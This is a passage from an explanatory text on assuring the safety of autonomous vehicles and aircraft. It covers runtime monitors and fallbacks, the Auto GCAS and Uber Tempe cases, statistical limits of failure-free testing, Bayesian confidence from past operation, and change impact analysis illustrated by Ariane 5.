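The standards body ASTM International has turned this design into F3269, a standard for aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones. The first edition came out in 2017 and the second in 2021. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, describe four trusted components: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor that checks for misbehaviour, a switch that selects which function's commands take effect, and a recovery function that keeps the aircraft safe.

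These components need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own, but assuring them takes less work because their software is smaller and simpler. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) also allows a person to act as either the complex function or the recovery function.

The most useful part for staged assurance is a rule about coverage. At every point in the complex function's intended range of operation, developers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. Where either is missing, they have to build it or forbid operation there. Applied to the yard truck, the rule gives these results:

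| Intended operation | Monitor | Fallback | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards at 5 m/s | Detects obstacles at 12 m | Stops in 7 m | Yes |
| Forwards at 8 m/s | Detects obstacles at 12 m | Needs 16 m to stop | No |
| Reversing across the yard | None, since the sensors face forwards | Brakes work | No |

The owner's request for 8 metres per second fails again. The monitor also slightly increases the sensor range needed, because the truck travels 0.8 metres between checks at that speed. A guaranteed range of 16 metres, which looked sufficient from the stopping distance alone, would be too short.

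ASTM lists easier upgrades among the benefits. Developers can change the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety argument depends on the parts around it. This makes the approach very attractive for software that changes every few weeks, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance does not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller.

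A new release of an untrusted function can make the system more dangerous, even if no trusted component changes, by needing the fallback more often. Suppose the yard truck's fallback fails once in every 100,000 times the monitor triggers it. If the route follower needs it twice a day, the fallback will fail about once every 137 years. If a new release needs it 100 times a day, it will fail about once every 2.7 years. This is another reason to keep counting how often obstacle stopping halts the truck.

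### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used in US Air Force F-16s since 2014, applies this design with the pilot as the untrusted function. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

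The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes within a buffer of the terrain, the system starts the recovery. On the F-16, it uses only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull at about five times the force of gravity. The designers could verify it thoroughly in advance, and pilots knew it from their training.

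Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked their requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Putting the system's purpose last makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots do so. The designers therefore needed to know when a recovery counts as unnecessary. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing and their own anxiety. The designers measured "time available", which is how long a recovery could be delayed before it would scrape the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. By the time less than that remains, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an automatic recovery isn't a nuisance.

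This ranking suits a machine whose untrusted function is a trained pilot who is nearly always right. False stops do much less harm to the yard truck's work, because each one takes only a few seconds and nobody is aboard to lose patience and switch the protection off. The truck's engineers can reasonably rank preventing collisions higher, though an owner who wants more trailers moved per shift may also be tempted to have the system made less sensitive.

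Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system and still gave those figures as a minimum, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on two of its aircraft types.

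People can disagree about what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center attributes all three recoveries to the software, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. A count of saves also omits the crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but that is a claim about capability, and a dozen saves are too few to confirm it.

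### Where the protection fails

A monitor needs accurate data to work reliably. If the yard truck's route follower and its obstacle stopping use the same sensor, mud on the lens can disable both, and the monitor will let the truck continue towards an obstacle it can't detect. In an F-16, a failed navigation unit could make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore required the system to stay inactive when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Software can check for components that have stopped sending signals and for readings outside a reasonable range.

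Such checks can miss data that look normal. In fog, the truck's sensor may receive no echo from a trailer 10 metres away, so its data look the same as they would in an empty yard. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that a system therefore needs to detect when it has left its operational design domain. For the truck, this might require a separate measurement of visibility.

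Sometimes the system can't reach a safe state. If a person steps out from behind a trailer 4 metres ahead and stands still, the truck will go from recoverable to unrecoverable between two checks. Even if it reacts at once, it will hit the person at about 3.9 metres per second (14 km/h). The switching rule can't prevent this because the monitor's model excludes obstacles that appear so close. To prevent the collision, the engineers would have to treat every blind corner as a possible obstacle and limit the truck to about 3.4 metres per second there.

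Stopping may also leave a vehicle somewhere dangerous. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback may be to circle. Road vehicles usually can stop, and European rules require an automated vehicle to come to a standstill through a "minimal risk" manoeuvre if it can't continue. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that the place where it stops is not necessarily safe. They list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might stop, including sensor faults, lost radio contact, flooding, flash ice and the behaviour of its passengers. Whether a stopping place is dangerous may depend on the reason for the stop.

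Kröger and Brettin also find that regulations mostly cover a vehicle only until it has stopped. Under European rules, it may drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone, but there is no procedure for removing a vehicle that remains defective. A remote operator, who may be responsible for several vehicles, must suddenly make sense of the situation after a long quiet period and decide whether moving the vehicle is riskier than leaving it where it is. They consider mistakes likely, though outside help seems indispensable at least while such vehicles are new.

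The yard truck would face the same problem if its route follower failed on a railway crossing. Driving another ten metres would be safer than stopping, but the truck's fallback can only brake. Adding a trusted function to steer the truck clear would make the fallback more complicated and harder to verify. The engineers could keep the route follower from entering the crossing unless the far side is clear, but it could still fail halfway across. The simplest solution may be to choose routes that avoid the crossing.

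Switching to the fallback can also cause harm. Auto GCAS must not begin a recovery during aerial refuelling, when another aircraft is attached, or when the aircraft it controls is flying too slowly. The yard truck could jackknife if it braked hard in a tight, wet bend while pulling an empty trailer. Its earlier brake tests may not cover this, since a careful human driver slows down before the bend. Engineers have to test the fallback from every kind of state the untrusted function might leave the truck in.

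A monitor with a single threshold can also switch back and forth rapidly, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. The fallback slows the truck until the state is recoverable, the route follower speeds up again, and the fallback brakes again a moment later. A common remedy is to keep the fallback in control until the system meets a stricter condition or a person resets it. For example, Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

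Multiple monitors can command different fallbacks at once, such as a climb to avoid the ground and a turn to avoid forbidden airspace. F3269 requires a clear order of priority so that the switch receives a single instruction. A rule that handles the most urgent danger first is easy to verify, but the aircraft may enter the forbidden airspace while it climbs. A combined system could find a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but this would take much more work.

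### The crash in Tempe

Developers can also remove the lower protection themselves. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

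The Volvo came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both while its own system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber explained that Volvo had designed the braking for a human driver and that it was not compatible with Uber's system. Two automatic systems that brake independently can conflict, but disabling Volvo's features left the car without their protection whenever the least proven software was in control.

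Uber did not fully replace what it had disabled. Its system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 45 miles per hour, but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking was designed to handle. The system was designed not to use emergency braking only to reduce the force of a crash, and it relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene. She was looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

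The car had plenty of room to stop when it first detected her. It was more than 100 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop from that speed, plus 20 metres for each second of delay. In Simplex terms, the state was recoverable for several seconds, but no trusted monitor was checking it. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

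The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The operator was both monitor and fallback, and Uber had gathered little evidence that a person could do that job for hours at a time. Fortune reports that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

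After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this reduced the risk of testing on public roads. The change also showed that engineers could solve whatever incompatibility there was.

### Two driving systems in one car

Some developers now build a driving system from conventional software to run alongside a learned one. In NVIDIA's software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end learned system does the main driving, while a parallel "classical" system provides redundancy and safety limits. The driver has to supervise throughout.

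*NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, an article by the software company Spyrosoft, explains that in this arrangement both systems propose paths and an arbiter picks the safer and more comfortable one, within an outer limit set by a mathematical safety rule. Comparing two plausible paths is harder than the job of a Simplex monitor, which only has to check whether the fallback can still recover. The arbiter therefore needs at least as much assurance as the classical system. The classical system also has to perceive the road and plan a path, so it is far more complicated than a brake or a single rehearsed manoeuvre.

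NVIDIA cites the CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme. The car's collision-avoidance features contributed to that rating, which is good evidence of how they perform in standard tests but little evidence of how well the arbiter chooses when the two systems disagree. NVIDIA also intends to use the same two-part design in cars that drive without supervision. In the CLA, an attentive driver can still correct a bad choice by the arbiter, so a good safety record in that car would not establish that the software is safe unsupervised. To get that evidence, developers could record every disagreement between the two systems and every intervention by the driver, then work out what the car would have done if left alone.

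## How much evidence each stage needs

How long a stage has to run without a failure depends on how rare failures have to be. Three months without a failure can rule out a fault that would stop the yard truck every month. For the rarest and worst failures, a long enough test would take longer than the truck's working life, so the team has to rely mostly on what it knew before the test began.

### The 3/*r* rule

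Suppose a system fails with probability *r* in each unit of exposure, which might be a trip, a mile or an hour. The chance that it gets through *n* units without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. The team doesn't want a bad system to pass by luck, so it chooses *n* to give a system with failure rate *r* only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

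After 3/*r* units without a failure, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *r*. For 99% confidence, it needs 4.6/*r* units. Here, "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of *r* or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true.

At 200 trips a day, the rule gives these times for the yard truck:

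| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 trips | 6,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 300,000 | 4.1 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 trips | 3,000,000 | 41 years |

The top and bottom rows match the faulty distance calculation described earlier, without and with the filter that masked it.

The standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even when nothing has broken, includes the same formula. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn that a team can't respond to a failure by extending the test until the results look acceptable, because that gives a bad system extra chances to pass. To tolerate one failure, a team has to plan for it from the start, which raises the requirement to about 4.7/*r*.

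The rule also makes it hard for good systems to pass. A system whose true rate is exactly *r* will fail the test 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate about 28 times lower than *r*.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the calculation to driverless cars. The death rate on US roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars, with about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could support a claim about injury rates.

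*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with the conclusion but notes that the calculation assumes the car and its pattern of use don't change. Few developers could keep their software fixed for 12.5 years. The miles accumulate much faster once a large fleet is in service, as Waymo's now is, but by then the public has already taken the risk.

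### Why testing can't reach the lowest rates

Aviation has stricter targets, commonly less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this figure as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

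Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli examine a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

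Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also add a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be.

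Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who knows only that a system has run for *t* hours without a failure should give it a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of surviving another *s* hours. After a thousand hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving another thousand and about one chance in a thousand of surviving another million.

Functions that act only occasionally are easier to test, because engineers can skip the time between uses. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines never credited safety software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 simulated demands by the 3/*r* rule. A test bench that applied the yard truck's brakes once a minute could make 30,000 stops in three weeks. This is an advantage of testing low layers separately, as long as the stops on the bench resemble those in the yard.

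### What earlier assurance adds

The alternative is to combine the test results with what the team already knows. The standard method is Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a probability expressing the team's confidence before the test, and updates it as results arrive.

Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, uses this to explain how scrutiny of a design supports claims that no test could. Let *P* be the probability that the software has no fault that could cause the failure in question. Let *q* be its chance of failing on each demand if it does have one. The probability of surviving *n* demands is then

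*S*(*n*) = *P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The result never falls below *P*, however large *n* becomes, because software without a fault keeps working indefinitely. The second term covers the possibility that the team was wrong and the software has a fault. This matters because if confidence in each of ten aircraft types is 90%, one of them can be expected to have a fault.

For example, suppose proofs, reviews and bench tests have given a team 90% confidence that its software is fault-free. If it isn't, it fails on one mission in 10,000. The chance of 30,000 missions without a failure is

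0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.905

Fault-free software accounts for 0.9 of that 0.905, so if the missions pass without a failure, the team's confidence that the software is fault-free rises to 0.9/0.905, or 99.4%.

The team then makes a modest change that has a 5% chance of adding a fault. Its confidence falls to 0.95 × 99.4%, or about 94.5%. Its doubt rises from about 0.6% to 5.5%, which undoes half of what the missions achieved. If a new fault would also cause a failure once in 10,000 missions, the team needs about 23,600 more clean missions to get back to 99.4%. Repeating the right tests could reduce the 5% with much less work.

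These figures depend heavily on *q*. If a fault would cause one failure in a million missions, 30,000 clean missions would raise the team's confidence only from 90% to 90.3%. Such a fault would also do less harm in the near future, so the team may not need to rule it out yet.

### How doubts add up across layers

Suppose the team is 99% confident in each of five layers, and the system needs all five. If the doubts are independent, the team's confidence in all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If they aren't independent, the worst case is that no two doubts overlap, so they add up to 5%. Betschinske and colleagues describe the same rule in ISO 21448 for combining two estimates.

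If a team is 99% confident in each of five layers, it can be at least 95% confident in all five together. But layers can also interact, and five layers have ten pairs. If the team is 99% confident in each pair as well, its guaranteed confidence in the whole falls to 85%. To guarantee 99% confidence in the five layers alone, it needs 99.8% confidence in each.

The allowed failure rate has to be divided among the layers too. If the complete truck must fail less often than *r*, and a failure in any of its five layers would make it fail, each layer might be allowed a failure rate of *r*/5. Showing that with 99% confidence takes 23/*r* failure-free units for every layer, compared with 3/*r* for testing the complete truck to 95%. Testing layer by layer therefore saves time only if the separate tests run much faster than the truck does, as they can for the brakes. Even then, it doesn't measure how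 often interactions between layers cause failures.

### Letting past operation justify the next period

A team can put its system into service before showing that it will be safe for its whole life. Rushby points out that a new aircraft type enters service with only a few aircraft, so its makers initially need confidence in perhaps the first six months. If those months go well, they support confidence in a longer period with more aircraft.

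*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) works out how long a period of future operation a record of safe operation can support, and calls this period the "confidence horizon". The method requires only the prior confidence *P* that the system has no dangerous fault and the amount of operation so far without a mishap. It assumes the worst value of *q*, so the assessor doesn't have to supply one. In this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them.

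In the earlier example, with 90% prior confidence and 30,000 clean missions, the worst fault for the next 30,000 missions would cause a failure about once in 42,000 missions. A more frequent fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a rarer one would probably take longer to cause one. Even in this worst case, the chance of another 30,000 clean missions is 97.4%.

The table gives the prior confidence a team needs for horizons of different lengths.

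| Next period, compared with past operation | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as long | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the bottom row, the prior is almost as high as the confidence the team wants to reach, so past operation adds almost nothing. The upper rows are more useful because they show that a team only 82% confident beforehand can double its total exposure at each step, with at least a 95% chance of no mishap each time.

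The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If the yard truck's engineers have 92% prior confidence, two clean months with one truck support ten more truck-months, which five trucks would use up in two months. Bishop and colleagues show that when vehicles enter service at a constant rate, a horizon of 5 times the past operation lasts only 1.45 times the past calendar time. In one of their examples, a fourfold jump in production after five years cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5. They suggest increasing production in steps to make the drop smaller.

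Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, objects to building confidence this way on public roads. In the summary of his *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that relying on mishap-free testing, or on a belief that the system is "probably perfect", exposes other road users to undue risk. He makes the same criticism of phased releases of software updates. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he calls "safety testing" with no driver in the car unsafe. He would instead extend operation based on the safety case.

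The objection is strongest when a company has little evidence besides miles driven without a mishap. Bishop and colleagues' method does require other evidence to support its prior, and it makes the size of the risk explicit. But a 95% chance of no mishap leaves a one-in-20 chance of one. An owner might accept that chance if the mishap is a dented trailer, but the risk of a death also falls on pedestrians who never agreed to it. The yard truck's engineers can limit that risk by keeping a person at the wheel or keeping people out of the yard until the horizon for serious injuries is long enough.

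### Where the prior comes from

The prior is the easiest number to get wrong. Bishop and colleagues note that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems came from expensive, extensively checked projects. AECL's unjustified figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25 would have been a disastrous prior, because no realistic amount of failure-free operation could have changed it much.

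Past success with a development method justifies only modest prior confidence in the next project. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight successes with no failures, that chance is 90%, provided the new project resembles the old ones.

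For driverless cars, it is doubtful that software can be fault-free. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that because their software has already had fatal failures, assessors should assume a failure rate above zero and aim for "safe enough". On his SRI International page, Rushby says that a developer with 90% prior confidence can be reasonably sure of safe operation for about ten times its past exposure, while one that relies only on miles driven can barely expect to repeat them safely. Learned perception software allows little of the scrutiny that could justify 90% confidence.

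A strong prior can shorten the test considerably. Bishop and colleagues report that 90% prior confidence that a car is 100 times safer than the average human driver reduces the required distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. But the developer starts out 90% sure that its cars far exceed the target, and the 69 million fatality-free miles only raise its confidence that they meet the target to 95%.

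### Exposure that doesn't match the use

These calculations assume that test conditions resemble the conditions of use. If a truck makes 30,000 trips on dry days, those trips provide very little evidence about how it will perform in rain. There are also many hard cases. Rushby mentions one set of test scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, but covering the other half took 5,287.

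*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much evidence carries over when an unchanged system moves to new conditions. In its example, a driverless car moves from winter to summer operation in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of its driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in each season.

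After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the conservative confidence that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. These winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 more summer ones would, and further winter scenarios add less and less.

This discount applies to a change that probably makes driving easier. The yard truck's owner wants a higher speed, which would make stopping harder, so the engineers have no grounds for the "no more dangerous" assumption. They therefore can't give the clean trips at the lower speed even this discounted credit.

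Records can also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can intervene unnecessarily or miss a danger, and a log that counts only "errors" doesn't distinguish the two. For the yard truck, four errors in 50,000 decisions would be excellent if they were all unnecessary stops, but unacceptable if they were missed pedestrians. The paper shows that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

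Classifying the errors takes work. If a truck brakes and doesn't hit anyone, engineers can't tell from the log whether it would have hit someone without braking. They have to reconstruct what would have happened, usually in simulation, and the classification can be wrong if the simulation is inaccurate.

### Proposals to reduce test mileage

Betschinske and colleagues assess ten ways to reduce the driving a developer needs. They find that all ten have substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace driving on real roads.

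One of the more practical methods is to count an event that happens more often than the harm. Suppose the yard's owner accepts no more than one injury in a million trips, and one missed obstacle in 100 leads to an injury. The truck can then miss an obstacle at most once in 10,000 trips. Testing for that rate takes 30,000 trips, or 150 days, while testing for the injury rate directly would take 41 years. The shorter test relies on the figure of one in 100, which needs its own evidence. That figure would rise with the truck's speed, since a faster collision is more likely to injure someone.

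Another method, importance sampling, makes dangerous events more common in simulation and corrects for it afterwards. If a simulator makes other cars cut in 1,000 times as often as they do in real traffic, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction removes the bias this introduces, but not errors in how the simulated drivers behave. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose importance sampling as one half of an independent test. The other half resembles a driving exam, with set manoeuvres at several levels of risk. They include the exam partly because, in a study they cite, more than 90% of driverless-car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

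Developers can also estimate a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, using a method described in *CUBICS* (2026), instead of pooling all their miles. If the yard truck has made 10,000 trips without a failure in clear weather and 40 in fog, then by the 3/*r* rule the foggy trips rule out only failure rates above about one in 13, however large the total is. The engineers could let the truck keep working in clear weather and send a driver with it in fog.

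## Which earlier evidence survives a new feature

The yard truck's engineers have a large file of evidence for operation at 5 metres per second, and the owner now wants 8. Engineers use change impact analysis to find out which parts of such a file still apply. Discarding all of it would waste months, but relying on all of it because most of the truck is the same could get somebody killed.

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, requires change impact analysis for safety software. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) states that engineers who modify something from an earlier phase must determine which software modules the change affects and which earlier safety activities to repeat.

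### One change, step by step

For the yard truck, the process has five steps:

1. Record what will change, including any further changes that the first one forces.
2. Trace which requirements, interface contracts, tests and safety-case claims depend on it.
3. Decide which evidence still applies.
4. Repeat or replace the rest.
5. Have someone who did not do the analysis review it, together with the updated safety case.

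At 8 metres per second, the truck needs to detect obstacles about 22.7 metres away, given the same allowances as before for sensor error, the monitor's checks and a person walking towards the truck. The present sensor has a guaranteed range of only 12 metres. The engineers therefore propose a new sensor with a guaranteed range of 25 metres, so they now have two changes to analyse, the one the owner requested and the new sensor.

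A team can record only the changes it knows about. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. The application's owner then can't freeze the version that the safety case describes.

The second step produces what *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* (2025) calls the impact set, which is every requirement the change may affect, directly or indirectly. The indirect effects are the hard ones to identify. Borg and colleagues interviewed 14 engineers at a company whose industrial control software has over a million lines of code. Developers there fill in a 12-question form for each change, covering, for example, which modules it modifies, which documents need revising and which tests to run. None of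 the engineers named the effects on code as a major difficulty, but several struggled to identify the affected tests, requirements and documents. One said of his own answers, "I'm not sure whether my answers are true or not."

For the third step, the engineers go through the file item by item.

| Evidence from the 5 m/s stage | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes hold a loaded truck on the yard's steepest slope | Keep | The truck is at rest, so its top speed doesn't matter |
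| The brakes slow the truck at 2.5 m/s² | Repeat from 8 m/s | Each stop produces 2.56 times as much heat |
| The brakes take hold within 0.4 seconds of detection | Repeat | The new sensor's data may take longer to process |
| The truck stays on its route in bends | Repeat at 8 m/s | The sideways force is 2.56 times as large |
| The sensor detects obstacles at 12 m | Discard, and test the new sensor to 25 m | The old sensor is no longer on the truck |
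| The truck has made thousands of clean trips | Discard as evidence about 8 m/s | Stopping was easier at 5 m/s |

The engineers should still store the discarded items, which will apply again if the truck has to go back to its old sensor and speed. They can also keep more of the evidence valid by limiting the change. If the route follower slows to 5 metres per second before every bend, the old cornering tests remain valid and only the straights need new ones.

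Some of the old obstacle tests are worth running again at the old speed with the new sensor. These regression tests check whether the change has broken something that used to work. For example, a sensor with a longer range may be worse at detecting low forklift forks close to the truck. But regression tests cover only what the truck could already do, so it could pass all of them and still be unable to stop from 8 metres per second.

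### Why an unchanged layer needs new evidence

According to the table, the brakes need new tests even though their parts and software haven't changed. A test result describes how a layer behaves under certain conditions, and the layers above help determine those conditions. The route follower's commands will now make the brakes absorb more energy, and several such commands in a row may make them hotter than in any earlier test. The brakes' contract didn't mention speed or temperature because it didn't need to at 5 metres per second. The new sensor could also delay the command to brake by taking up time on a shared computer.

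Engineers can sort old evidence this way only if they recorded the conditions in which it was collected. For driving data, Salako and Muhammad suggest grouping a monitor's decisions by software version, road type, weather and speed band. In their invented log, a decision made at 14.9 metres per second belongs to a different group from one made at 15.1. Such boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, but an assessor must then give a reason before using data from one group to support a claim about another. If the engineers didn't record the load during the yard truck's brake tests, they will have to repeat the tests, even if the originals were good enough.

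### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996 because of software that had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and the other ready to take over. Their design was practically the same as one used on Ariane 4.

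Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It produced meaningful results only while the rocket stood still, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

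The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The developers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left horizontal bias and two others unprotected, reasoning that these were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

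On Ariane 4, horizontal bias couldn't reach the limit during those 40 seconds. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The failure then unfolded within seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, horizontal bias exceeded the limit in the backup unit. The conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
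2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which read it as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore its boosters loose, which triggered its self-destruct system.

The alignment software would have switched itself off about ten seconds later.

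The backup was useless because the designers had planned for random hardware failures. If one computer breaks, it makes sense to shut it down and use the other. A design error is present in both computers, and here the same conditions triggered it in both at almost the same moment. The board noted that both computers were healthy when they were shut down and could have continued to send their best estimates.

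The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The supplier tested the unit rigorously against heat, vibration and other stresses, but nobody tested it with the new rocket's expected motion. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted that the reasons were technically valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier qualification, or use on Ariane 4, had validated the units for Ariane 5. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

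Because horizontal velocity was an input to the software, a change impact analysis that started from the new trajectory could have found the fault, while one that started from a list of modified code would have missed it. The case also counts against Rodney Brooks's rule of never altering a working layer. Switching off the alignment software at lift-off would have been a change and carried some risk, but leaving it unchanged kept a function running that Ariane 5 did not need.

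The board recommended that no software function run in flight unless it is needed. It also recommended putting trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and looking for hidden assumptions about the values that equipment supplies. Its fourth recommendation was to state the restrictions on a unit's use explicitly, which had not been done when Ariane 5 took over this one.

### Reusing components

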